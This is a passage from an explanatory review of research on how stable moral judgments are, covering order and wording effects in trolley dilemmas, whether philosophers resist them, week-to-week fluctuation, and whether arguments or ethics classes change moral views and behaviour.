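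Schwitzgebel and Cushman concluded that philosophers showed about the same order effects as other academics. They found no difference between the groups on average ratings of the cases. On the equivalence ratings, the shift was roughly 14 percentage points for all philosophers, including ethicists, and about 22 for the whole sample. A direct test of whether philosophers shifted less fell short of significance (p = 0.08, meaning that if there were no real difference, chance would produce one at least this large about 8% of the time). Philosophers may therefore be modestly less affected by order, but the study was too small to confirm this, and they were still far from immune.

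Philosophers did not appear to be less affected by wording than other academics. In the disease and nuclear scenarios, 32% of philosophers chose the risky program when the first version they read used "saved", and 79% did when it used "die". This gap of 47 points was larger than the 40-point gap among other academics, but chance could easily explain the difference. The wording of the first scenario also influenced philosophers' answers to the second about as much as it influenced other people's.

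Of the philosophers, 62% had heard of framing effects like this one, and 13% considered themselves experts on them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not find a smaller effect in either group. They also cite research in which intelligence analysts were more prone than college students to the same kind of framing. A general weakness in reasoning is unlikely to explain the philosophers' results. In another study Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite, philosophers did better than other people on math problems designed to invite a quick wrong answer.

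### The doctrine result fails to repeat

In the 2015 questionnaire, 59% of philosophers endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect when Switch had come first and 62% when Push or Drop had. This small difference is in the opposite direction from the one in 2012. Allowing for chance, the true shift could be anything from 12 points in the new direction to 6 points in the 2012 direction, which rules out an effect of 16 points under the conditions of the second study.

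| Group | Endorsed the doctrine, order favoring different ratings | Endorsed the doctrine, order favoring equal ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 2012: philosophers, by order of trolley-type cases | 62% | 46% |
| 2012: philosophers, by order of trolley-type and moral luck cases | 70% | 28% |
| 2012: ethics PhDs, by order of trolley-type and moral luck cases | 62% | 29% |
| 2015: philosophers, by order of trolley cases | 59% | 62% |
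| 2015: other academics, by order of trolley cases | 51% | 58% |

This failure deserves as much weight as the original finding, because the answers about the doctrine were the best evidence that order alone could leave two groups of philosophers with different moral views. The ratings of the trolley cases are weaker evidence, since people gave their first rating before reading the second case.

The failure also bears on whether philosophers use their intuitions well. If order changes their ratings of Switch but not their view of the doctrine, their theories may be more stable than their judgments about cases. The 2015 results fit this hopeful possibility better than the 2012 results do.

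Differences in the 2015 study may explain the discrepancy. The disease and nuclear scenarios came between the trolley cases and the question about the doctrine, the questionnaire had no cases about moral luck or omissions, and half the respondents had instructions to reflect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked separately at the 66 philosophers whose situation most resembled the original one. These philosophers had read Push and Switch without instructions to reflect, and did not know of earlier research on philosophers' responses to trolley problems. The doctrine had the support of 22 out of 40 (55%) in one order and 14 out of 26 (54%) in the other, but with so few people the comparison could have missed even a large effect.

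The average shift across the two studies, weighted by size, is about 4 points in the direction of the 2012 result, which is too small to distinguish from zero. This average is not evidence about the shift from 70% to 28% in moral luck cases, because the 2015 study did not include any.

In the 2015 study, the principles philosophers endorsed varied with which cases they had read, but not with the order of the cases. The researchers asked whether harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way is morally better or worse than harming someone impersonally. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said it was better, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Among the other academics, 60% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike. The groups may have learned different things because they read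 different stories, but it is hard to see what they could properly learn about the doctrine from one story that they could not learn from the other.

### Other experiments on philosophers

The same two researchers ran both studies. Other teams have also tested philosophers, mostly on influences other than order, with mixed results.

Tobia and colleagues tested whether moral judgments change when a case is about "you" instead of a stranger. They surveyed undergraduates and philosophers, the latter at a 2011 American Philosophical Association conference. In one case, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the rest if the visitor shoots one. Among philosophers, 36% thought they would be obliged to shoot, but only 9% thought a man named Jim would be. Undergraduates showed the opposite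 pattern, with 19% thinking they would be obliged to shoot and 53% thinking Jim would be.

In Switch, 89% of philosophers said that "you" may throw the switch and 64% said that "John" may. Undergraduates in an earlier study had again been more likely to say that "John" may than that "you" may. Tobia and colleagues argued that philosophers were as biased as students, but in the opposite direction.

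The samples were small, with 62 philosophers judging the first case and 49 the second, and the finding has not replicated. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested the effect in a much larger experiment and found no sign of it in philosophers or lay people. They also mention another failed replication. A related claim, that the smell of a disinfectant shifts philosophers' moral judgments, comes from a type of experiment that Horvath describes as generally unreliable. Neither result should still count against the expertise defense.

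Horvath reports that he, Wiegmann and Meyer found in 2020 that specialists in moral philosophy were no less susceptible to order effects than lay people. The team also gave people two versions of a case like Push. One offered a choice between pushing the person and doing nothing, and the other added four intermediate options. Ethicists' judgments about pushing and doing nothing differed significantly depending on which version they saw first. Lay people's judgments did not, but a significant result in one group and a null result in the other don't by themselves show that the groups differ. The extra options might also have reminded people of things to consider, though it is puzzling that experts would need reminding.

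The best evidence in favor of ethicists comes from Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment, which failed to replicate the result about "you" and Jim. They gave moral philosophers and lay people five moral scenarios, each built around a known bias in judgment. In one, a shark is swimming toward five people, and a man named Carl can divert it by making a noise, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants read that Carl should make the noise, "which will result in the five swimmers being saved". Others read that it would result in the fisherman being killed. The difference in wording significantly changed lay people's agreement that Carl should make the noise, but not the philosophers'.

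Across all five scenarios combined, the wording affected both groups. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not significant. When the five biases were considered individually, philosophers were clearly susceptible to one, the contrast between lives saved and lives lost in a risky choice, which had also strongly affected them in 2015. When Schwitzgebel asked about the shark result, Wiegmann acknowledged that it would no longer be significant after correcting for testing five effects at once, but he still expected it to replicate.

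A modest advantage of this kind is of little practical use to a philosopher because, as Horvath and Wiegmann point out, she can't tell in advance which cases she judges better than lay people and which she judges just as badly. They suggest that researchers might eventually establish philosophers' expertise one bias at a time.

Horvath also describes a 2019 experiment in which Guido Löhr gave the same people different versions of a thought experiment about the experience machine, a device that would give you a lifetime of perfectly convincing pleasant experiences. Philosophers answered somewhat more consistently than lay people did, so training may help a little here too, but 29% of the philosophers were still inconsistent.

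### Would a philosopher just repeat her usual answer?

Suppose Ruth is now a professor who has taught Push and Switch for twenty years. If a survey asks her about them, Rini would expect her to report the view she already holds. She formed that view long before the survey, so the order of the questions could not affect it. A lay person who has never heard of trolley problems has to judge the cases for the first time. The two are doing different tasks, so comparing their answers is a poor way to find out whether training improves judgment.

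But order did affect some philosophers in 2012, and Rini asks why they did not simply repeat judgments they had already made. She considers four explanations: some may not have been real experts, some may have answered too carelessly to recognize the cases, some may never have formed an opinion, and some may hold opinions that change from one occasion to the next.

Rini thinks only changing opinions could threaten the expertise defense, and only if philosophers mistake them for considered judgments. She notes that in a survey of professional philosophers, only 48% simply accepted or rejected turning the trolley. The rest gave answers such as "leaning toward" one side or said there was no fact of the matter. She also cites an experiment by the psychologist Jennifer Cole Wright, in which order had less effect on judgments that lay people felt confident about. If philosophers are as aware of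 their own uncertainty as lay people are, those affected by order may have known not to trust their answers.

Rini was writing about the 2012 study. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study partly to answer objections like hers, and its results make most of her explanations less plausible. Carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause, since making people slow down did not reduce the effect. Unfamiliarity is also an unlikely main cause, because 77% of the philosophers knew both the trolley problem and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, and order affected them no less than the rest. Most importantly, 40% of the philosophers said they had held a stable opinion on these issues before taking part. Order affected their equivalence ratings as much as it affected other philosophers' ratings, and if anything slightly more.

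This counts against the idea that philosophers can tell which of their judgments to trust, but it doesn't refute it. About 200 philosophers claimed a stable opinion, so few that only a fairly large difference between them and the rest would have shown up. They also answered just one general question about stability, after rating the cases. Ruth could truthfully say that she has always thought the switch permissible and the shove impermissible without having a settled view of where either belongs on a seven-point scale. Equivalence ratings partly avoid this problem, because someone with her opinion should rate Push worse than Switch whichever she reads first.

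Rini proposed a more demanding test, in which researchers would ask philosophers how confident they are in each judgment, let them answer that they have no settled view, and question them again later. In both of their studies, Schwitzgebel and Cushman instead compared different philosophers who had read the cases in different orders, so they never observed an individual changing her mind. They still suspect that order stops mattering at some level of expertise, and would not expect it to sway someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, but they have found no evidence of where that level might be.

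Horvath would prefer philosophers to stop relying on expert intuition at all. He thinks they should always argue for their verdicts on cases, as he believes many already do. Ruth would then have to explain why diverting the trolley differs from pushing the man, and her colleagues could assess her reason even if the order of the cases had first suggested it to her.

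## How many moral judgments are unstable, and does that make them unreliable?

Most order experiments compare different people, so they can't show how many individuals would have answered differently in the other order. Researchers could ask the same person twice, once in each order, but she might change her answer even if the order stayed the same. They therefore also need to know how often people change their answers when they read the same cases again in the same order.

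In *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, Helzer and colleagues (2017) gave 122 adults sacrificial dilemmas, cases like Switch and Push in which one loss prevents a greater one. Participants said whether each of five actions was appropriate, and answered again at least eight days later. The correlation between people's average answers in the two sessions was .66. A correlation of 1 would mean that the first average predicted the second perfectly, and 0 that it didn't help predict it.

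An average can stay the same even when many individual judgments change. Someone who approved of the first two actions in one session and of the last two in the next would have the same average both times.

### Six dilemmas, a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked at each dilemma separately. They asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, whether someone should cause one death so that five others could live. Participants rated six dilemmas from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither", then rated them again six to eight days later. Each person saw the same order both times, so order can't explain any changes in their ratings. The researchers altered only the characters' names, to make it less likely that people would remember the first session.

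| Dilemma | Proposed action | Changed rating | Crossed the midpoint | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | Divert poison gas into a room with one worker | 56% | 20% | .55 |
| Shark | Lure a shark away from five swimmers and toward one | 55% | 16% | .62 |
| Expedition | Kill a fellow hostage so that a guard will free the rest | 55% | 16% | .66 |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find the group | 51% | 12% | .74 |
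| Footbridge | Push a man in front of a runaway railroad car | 48% | 10% | .72 |
| Transplant | Kill a patient for organs | 30% | 8% | .61 |

The correlation again averaged .66. On a typical dilemma, 14% of people switched sides of the midpoint ("neither"), and about another 11% moved onto it or off it. Those who switched sides moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of them were not just making small shifts around the midpoint. The switching was not limited to a few careless people either. The researchers had already excluded anyone who failed an attention check, and 54% of the rest switched sides on at least one dilemma, though only about 5% did so on three or more.

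These figures also give a separate measure of how settled people are about each case, which the order experiments lacked. Gas, the closest of the six dilemmas to Switch, had the most reversals, twice as many as Footbridge, which is essentially Push. So people seem to waver anyway on the kind of case that order affects most.

### Did they have reasons for changing?

Some people may have thought about the dilemmas during the week and changed their minds. Arguments can change moral judgments, but these participants were given none. To find out whether reasons explained the changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited everyone back for a third session after another week. Their analysis included 241 people.

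People who switched sides between the first two sessions were more likely than others to switch between the second and third, with odds about five times as high. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat this as evidence against the idea that most changes were made for reasons, since such changes should usually last.

The test is weaker than it sounds, because people who switched once can be more likely than others to switch again even if most of them don't. In the second interval, 12% of answers crossed the midpoint. Together with the fivefold odds, this implies that very roughly a third of the earlier switchers switched back. If answers merely fluctuated between two sides, a third answer would be as likely to match the first as the second, so about half should have switched back, or somewhat fewer if some people landed on the midpoint. Fluctuation could therefore account for most of the changes,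 but some may have been lasting changes of mind.

The other evidence fits this. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for about 19% of the switches. People who scored higher on open-minded thinking were no more likely to switch. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong caution that people often don't know what changed their judgments, so the self-reports are weak evidence on their own.

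### Are other moral judgments steadier?

Sacrificial dilemmas pit two strong moral demands against each other, so they might make people waver more than ordinary moral questions do. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, expected this when he compared the dilemmas with two questionnaires about general moral statements, such as that people should be willing to do anything to help a family member.

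On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, correlations between sessions ranged from .46 to .83, depending on the study and the area of morality. On the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, they ranged from .66 to .87. Rehren also reanalyzed data from 127 people who had answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times. Depending on the area of morality, an average of 13% to 20% switched sides on a statement over two and a half years, and 10% to 15% over the following year. He concluded that judgments about the dilemmas were not unusually unstable.

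However, the dilemmas produced about as many reversals in a week as the general statements did in a year or more. Judgments about the general statements may be more stable, or most fluctuation may appear within days and increase little after that. To find out, researchers would need to give the same people both kinds of question at the same intervals.

### At least 21 people in 100

Order changes some answers in addition to this fluctuation. In the larger study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 24% of respondents rated Push and Switch alike when Switch came first, and 45% did when Push came first. This difference implies that order determines the answer for at least 21% of people.

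Imagine 100 people, each of whom would give a definite answer in each order. Some would rate the cases alike in both orders; call their number *a*. Another *u* people would rate them alike only if Push came first, and *v* people only if Switch came first. The results then require:

- *a* + *v* = 24
- *a* + *u* = 45

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *u* − *v* = 21. The number of people whose answer depends on order is *u* + *v*, which equals 21 + 2*v*. If nobody moves in the unusual direction, *v* is 0 and the number is 21. If ten people do, the number is 41, because ten more people must move in the usual direction to keep the difference at 21. Since *v* can't exceed 24, the largest possible number is 69.

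The published percentages are therefore consistent with a shift in judgment by anywhere from 21 to 69 people in 100. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of this range, since a figure near the top would require almost as many people to move one way as the other, which seems unlikely. But it is quite possible that some people moved in the opposite direction, because in the lifeboat experiment, reading one case pushed judgments of the next case away from judgments of the first.

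Testing the same people under both conditions would narrow the range. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did this for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argued that comparisons between groups can't accurately show how widespread such effects are, and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. In such experiments, people who remember their first answer may repeat it, which hides an effect, and ordinary fluctuation in answers can look like an effect. If one person in seven switches sides when nothing has changed, researchers need a comparison group that sees the same version twice.

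### From instability to error

A person who gives opposite answers to the same question can't be right both times, so instability limits accuracy. Suppose the question of whether Push and Switch are morally alike has a correct answer, and that a share *f* of people flip with the order. Each of them is right in one order and wrong in the other, so they are right half the time. Even if everyone else is always right, average accuracy over the two orders is at most 1 − *f*/2. With *f* at its minimum of 0.21, the limit is 89.5%.

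By the same reasoning, if 14% of people switch sides on a dilemma when retested a week later, at most 93% of all answers across the two sessions can be correct.

The 89.5% limit is generous because it assumes that everyone whose answer doesn't depend on order is right, even though those people disagree with one another. If the same answer is correct for everyone, the most people are right if the cases do differ. In one order 76% of people gave that answer, and in the other 55% did, for an average of 65.5%. In that case, disagreement between people lowers the limit much more than order does.

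Whether that disagreement counts as error depends on what moral judgments are about. If there is one moral truth for everyone, many of these people are wrong whatever order they read the cases in. If what Ruth should think depends on her own values, her neighbor may correctly think something else, and Ruth need only worry about being inconsistent with herself. The relevant limit is then 89.5%.

### Wording and ways of asking

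McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021), in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, pooled 146 experiments with nearly 50,000 participants. Each experiment described the same options either by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones, such as deaths. In experiments that gave different versions to different people, the average effect was d = 0.50.

That figure is probably too high. Small studies with weak effects were scarce, and a suspicious number of results fell around the threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest weaker results went unpublished. Adding 93 estimated results to make up for the missing ones lowered d to 0.22. For a question on which people are about evenly divided, a d of 0.50 means a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two wordings, and 0.22 means about 9.

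About 85% of the results came from the disease problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, or from slight variations on it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman modeled the disease scenario they gave to philosophers on this problem. In the original, 72% of people preferred the program with a certain outcome when they read that it would save 200 of 600 people, and 22% did when they read that 400 would die. People who answer this question say which program they favor, which may not be a moral judgment at all. The pooled average is therefore weak evidence of how much wording changes judgments of right and wrong.

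Even the method of asking can reverse a moral ranking. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues (2024) ran six studies with 719 people. They compared directly killing one person to save many with indirectly killing one person to save a few. People who rated the actions separately rated the direct killing as worse, but people who judged them side by side rated it as better. The reversal also occurred when the same people judged the actions both ways.

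This could be reasonable, because someone who sees both actions together learns how many lives the alternative would save and may realize that she gave the number too little weight. That justification is weaker for another of the team's results. In a matching task, people fill in a missing value that would make two options equally good. Their answers favored the direct killing more often than people did when choosing between the two actions or rating them. The facts are much the same in each task, so the method seems to have changed how much weight people gave to the number of lives. Landy and colleagues see this as support for the view that people sometimes construct moral judgments on the spot, instead of reporting opinions they already hold.

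### Is this enough to distrust moral intuitions?

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also worked on the meta-analysis and on both studies with Rehren, thinks framing effects undermine moral intuitionism. This is the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument in steps:

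1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions need support from inference.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So moral intuitions in those circumstances need support from inference.

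The conclusion leaves room for justified moral beliefs. Ruth could still be justified in condemning the push, but she would need an argument.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step and challenges the second and third. She argues that a small chance that wording or order determined a judgment doesn't make the judgment unreliable, so Sinnott-Armstrong has to show that the chance is large. She tried to estimate it from published experiments. In one, a man lies to a buyer about a defect in his car. When people read the version with a stranger as the buyer first, 88% rated lying to a friend as worse, compared with 66% when they read the friend version first. Demaree-Cotton inferred that order would have changed the answers of 22% of people. Across all the significant effects she found, the average share changed was 20%, far below the 45% probability of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested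 is enough to remove justification.

McDonald and colleagues reject this inference because the difference between two groups is not the probability that framing determines a randomly chosen person's judgment. By the earlier arithmetic, a difference of 20 points means that at least 20% of people flip, so Demaree-Cotton's 80% is the largest share of judgments that framing could have left unchanged in such an experiment.

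Her estimate is also too high in one respect, because she counts every judgment that depends on framing as a mistake. People who flip are right half the time, so if 20% flip, framing guarantees an error rate of only 10%. Framing alone would guarantee an error rate of 45% only if 90% of people flipped, but the biggest difference in her survey was 40 points, from the Göttingen experiment with five trolley cases.

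Sinnott-Armstrong's argument therefore needs other sources of error. Demaree-Cotton herself raises the possibility that several influences act on the same judgment. If three independent influences could each change the answers of 20% of people, 49% of people would be vulnerable to at least one. She knew of no experiments on such combinations. People whose answers never change may also be consistently wrong, and no experiment on framing could detect that.

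Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80% reliability is enough as a starting point, if people remain open to reasons for doubt. McDonald and colleagues reply that moral mistakes can split families and end friendships, so even a modest error rate may call for a second check. The evidence makes a second check reasonable for cases like Switch, on which many people waver anyway, but it does not show that people should distrust their moral judgments in general.

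### Judgments about what counts

Some intuitionists never relied on verdicts about particular actions. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought it self-evident that certain facts count for or against an action, but denied that anyone can know for certain what to do once all those facts are weighed. Philip Stratton-Lake has used this distinction to defend intuitionism. He suggests that Ruth may change her mind about throwing the switch, but will hardly stop thinking that a death counts against it.

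Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested this prediction in several experiments. People rated how much they agreed, for example, that rescuing five people counts in favor of pushing the button. Changing the agent from "Abigail" to "you" made no detectable difference. Order had some effect, which Andow considered minor. He concluded that critics now have to show that judgments about relevance are as fragile as verdicts.

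Some of his own results support the critics. In the most carefully worded experiment, 93% of people who read Switch first agreed that saving the five was at least one moral reason to push the button. Only 75% agreed if they had first read about pushing someone off a bridge. This 18-point drop is nearly as large as the 21-point shift in equivalence ratings. Across the experiments, about one person in five also gave inconsistent answers, for example saying that a death counts against acting in one case but not in the other.

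Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many people had misread the question and judged whether the action was right overall. He reran two of the experiments and added clearer versions, in which participants first answered what the agent should do and then read that the next questions were about single aspects of the action. In the rerun of an order experiment, agreement that saving the five counts in favor of acting in Switch fell from 91% to 62% when the push case came first. In the clearer version, it was 95% in one order and 93% in the other. Overall agreement with the statements rose from about 70% to about 90%, and inconsistent answers fell by more than half, to between 10% and 12%.

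About the same share of people, 10% or 11%, failed a simple question about which of three people was the shortest, so much of the remaining disagreement may be due to inattention. However, the new statements were somewhat leading, since people read that the death was "a negative aspect" before they were asked whether it counted against the action. Dabbagh also changed several things at once, including the answer scale, so it is unclear which change removed the order effect.

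If judgments about relevance are this stable, they give a moral theory a firmer but limited starting point. Almost everyone can agree that the one death counts against turning the trolley and the five rescues count in favor. Ruth still has to decide which matters more, and that is the decision that order and wording seem to affect.

### Cases hardly anyone has tested

Experimenters choose dilemmas because people disagree about them. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, an online review of these studies, lists order experiments with samples of 17 to 1,389 people. The review reports signs of publication bias but concludes that the order effect is probably real. It adds that judgments about some cases seem stable, and it predicts that reading another case first would never lead people to judge murder for fun acceptable, which is surely right but is not an experimental finding.

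The philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau similarly insists that no change of wording or context would alter his belief that deliberately torturing and humiliating a child is wrong. Demaree-Cotton expects experiments to support his claim. Outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people have strong attitudes or a personal stake, and most people have stronger attitudes about cruelty than about trolleys. Luttrell and Togans (2020), in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*, likewise note that attitudes tend to withstand direct challenge when people see them as moral. But Demaree-Cotton acknowledges that researchers have yet to study everyday, unambiguous moral questions.

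The existing questionnaires are no substitute. On the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, for example, people rate how much they agree that hurting a defenseless animal is one of the worst things a person could do. Someone might agree one year and disagree the next because she has thought of worse things, without ever doubting that hurting the animal is wrong.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also note that their dilemmas all involve causing a death, so the results may not carry over to questions about honesty or fairness, or to lesser harms such as insults and property damage. They add that they tested no professional philosophers. A study of plain cruelty would need an especially good attention check, because if only a few people in a hundred changed their answers, most of them might have misread the question.

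## Do arguments made by people change moral judgments?

Most of the people whose answers changed from one week to the next had heard no new argument. When researchers do give people one, the results seem to conflict. Reading one story can lower people's agreement with a moral principle for hours, and one class on factory farming can change what food students buy. Yet people who read reasons against a decision they have just made usually stick to it.

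### Strong and weak arguments

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) tested whether people respond to the quality of an argument by giving some of them a good argument and others a bad one for the same conclusion. They used a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together. Psychologists often use such stories as evidence that people condemn an act because of how it feels and only then look for reasons. Royzman, Kim and Leeman critically reexamine this interpretation in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (2015).

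The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding harms children, so it is no reason to condemn a couple who use contraception. The weak argument was that sex between them adds to the amount of love in the world. Some people answered immediately and others had two minutes to think. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one did, but only among those who had time to think.

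This finding has not held up. Herec, Sykora and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, repeated the experiment twice with Czech students and much larger samples. Among 347 students, neither the strength of the argument nor the time to think made a detectable difference. Among 717, the strong argument was very slightly more persuasive, but extra time did not add to its advantage. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, the original paper's entry in an online catalog of replications, lists two more failures. At least one was for a different experiment, in which solving tricky puzzles first had seemed to make people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

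More recent work suggests that reflection may even favor judgments based on moral norms. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes experiments by Ng, Luke and Gawronski with samples of 165, 249 and 503 people. Thinking about the reasons for their choices made participants more sensitive to moral norms, but no more or less sensitive to consequences.

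### Reasons against a decision already made

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for the option they had chosen, for the other option, or for both. People who read only opposing reasons changed their decisions more often than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people in every group kept their decision.

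Participants also rated the reasons for their own choice more favorably than the reasons against it. Stanley and colleagues see this as motivated reasoning. Some of the difference could instead arise because people chose the option whose reasons they already found stronger. But the pattern appeared whatever strategy people said they had used to decide.

The effect of opposing arguments also depends on the case. Corral and Rutchick (2023) had people read either Switch or Push and then tick which of eight arguments they were considering. In each of the first two experiments, which had about 800 participants, arguments against turning the trolley lowered approval of Switch, with a d of at least 0.33. Arguments for pushing the man had no detectable effect on approval of Push in the first experiment but raised it in the second. A list with arguments on both sides changed judgments of Switch in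 both experiments but did not change judgments of Push in either. Arguments for the usual verdict did not change judgments, perhaps because people had already thought of them.

In two further experiments, Corral and Rutchick varied when people read the opposing arguments and when they answered. The arguments worked best when people waited two minutes before giving their judgment. This partly supports the idea that an argument needs time to work, but the researchers did not compare good arguments with bad ones.

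Argument and the order of cases have their largest effects on the same case, and people tend to waver on such cases anyway. An argument probably moves people more easily when they are already unsure of their answer.

### A principle and a counterexample

In reflective equilibrium, a person can reject a principle because it conflicts with a firm judgment about a case. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether people with no philosophical training do this without being told to. The principle was that when lives are at stake, people should use "whatever means necessary" to save as many as possible. Most people strongly agree with it, but most also think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use his organs to save five others.

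In the first experiment, one group judged the surgeon's case and a control group judged other stories. Both groups then rated the principle on a slider with no numbers, which made it hard to remember their exact answers later. People who had judged the surgeon's case agreed with the principle less than the control group did. The difference was d = 0.79 immediately afterwards and d = 0.59 about six hours later.

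Some participants may have repeated their first answer later just to be consistent. In the second experiment, Horne and colleagues therefore asked some people about the principle only after the six hours. If we randomly picked one of these people who had read the surgeon's case and one who had not, the one who had not would agree with the principle more about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the case had no effect. Among people who rated the principle immediately, the figure was about 82%.

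Only 67 of the 195 people in the first experiment came back for the second part, and only 117 of 373 remained in the analysis of the second experiment. Those who returned had given similar initial ratings to those who didn't, but six hours is a short time for a change in moral belief.

It is also unclear what changed. Horne and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have read "whatever means necessary" without thinking of killing an innocent person. Those people may have learned from the surgeon's case what the sentence implied, without changing what they believed. But philosophical counterexamples often work this way too. Ruth gave up the principle of saving the most lives because she saw from Push what it required.

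Participants in these experiments supplied the objection themselves, by condemning the surgeon, rather than hearing an argument from someone else. Horne and colleagues suggest this is why the method works, since people readily dismiss outside evidence against their moral views but find it harder to dismiss a conflict between two things they already believe.

### Behind a veil of ignorance

Another way to make people supply their own argument is to have them reason behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, choosing as if they did not know which of the people affected they would be. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tried this with particular moral decisions in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*.

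In Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), Huang described an experiment in which participants chose where to donate $200. The money could cure one American of blindness or go to a charity in India, where it would help two people. Before deciding, some participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of the three people who might benefit, which gave them a one-in-three chance of being helped by the American donation and a two-in-three chance of being helped by the Indian one. These participants were more likely than the others to give the actual donation to the Indian charity.

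Huang and colleagues found similar shifts toward saving the greater number in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a question about policy for driverless cars. They report that neither thinking about probabilities nor taking other people's perspectives in a general way explains the effect. Participants answered the ordinary version of each question right after the exercise, so these results don't show how long the effect lasts.

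The exercise can counteract self-interest. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients (*Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*). Older participants normally opposed this but supported it after imagining that they did not know their own age. The pattern appeared in two samples, of 414 and 1,276 people.

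Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, go further and argue that their findings support consequentialism. This argument is less convincing, because the equal chances almost guarantee the result. If Ruth imagines that she is equally likely to be any of the six people in Push, pushing gives her a five-in-six chance of surviving, so even a selfish person would choose it. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* cites a study in which veil-of-ignorance and utilitarian wordings of two lifesaving dilemmas produced the same answers.

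Rawls gave people behind the veil no probabilities of ending up in each position, and he expected them to protect whoever would end up worst off. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, people chose a principle for how an AI assistant should help members of a group, and those behind the veil favored helping the worst-off more often than those who were not. So the veil can move people in different directions depending on how the exercise describes the choice. Someone who rejects equal chances as a model of fairness has no reason to defer to judgments that rely on them.

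### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

A university class gives people much more time with an argument than any of these experiments did. In a 2013 draft, Schwitzgebel reviewed studies of whether ethics classes change behavior. The studies suggested no overall effect, though he thought there were too few to draw a conclusion.

In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) then ran a larger test with 1,332 students in four philosophy classes. Some students studied the ethics of eating meat, while a control group studied charitable giving. Each student read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and joined a 50-minute discussion led by a teaching assistant.

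Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied the ethics of eating meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. Among campus food purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the control group. Schwitzgebel and colleagues also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but too few students redeemed them to show any effect.

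This is better evidence than a change in survey answers alone, because students who only wanted to please their teachers had little reason to change what they ate for lunch. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, the team saw no sign of meat-eating going back up during the two months it monitored.

The researchers disagreed about the cause. Scientific American's *Ethics Lesson May Hold outside the Classroom* reports that Schwitzgebel, who had predicted no effect, thought rational argument probably mattered least and that the video may have had an emotional impact. Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part. The team had chosen meat partly because students' attitudes to it are variable and unstable, so a single class would probably have less effect on more settled views.

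Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer's later study, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, involved 730 students in three classes. All read James Rachels's "Basic Argument for Vegetarianism" and discussed it for 50 minutes, and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. Students again ate less meat afterwards. The video made no detectable difference to their stated opinions, which suggests that the reading and discussion were enough to change those opinions.

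Oktar, Lerner and colleagues asked 137 students in an introductory moral philosophy course and 62 other students about issues such as eating meat, abortion and euthanasia at the start and end of a semester (*Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, 2023). The comparison group's answers changed somewhat, but the philosophy students' answers changed by an average of 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale and more often crossed from one side of an issue to the other. Views on eating meat and on buying luxuries instead of giving to charity changed most, while views on abortion barely changed.

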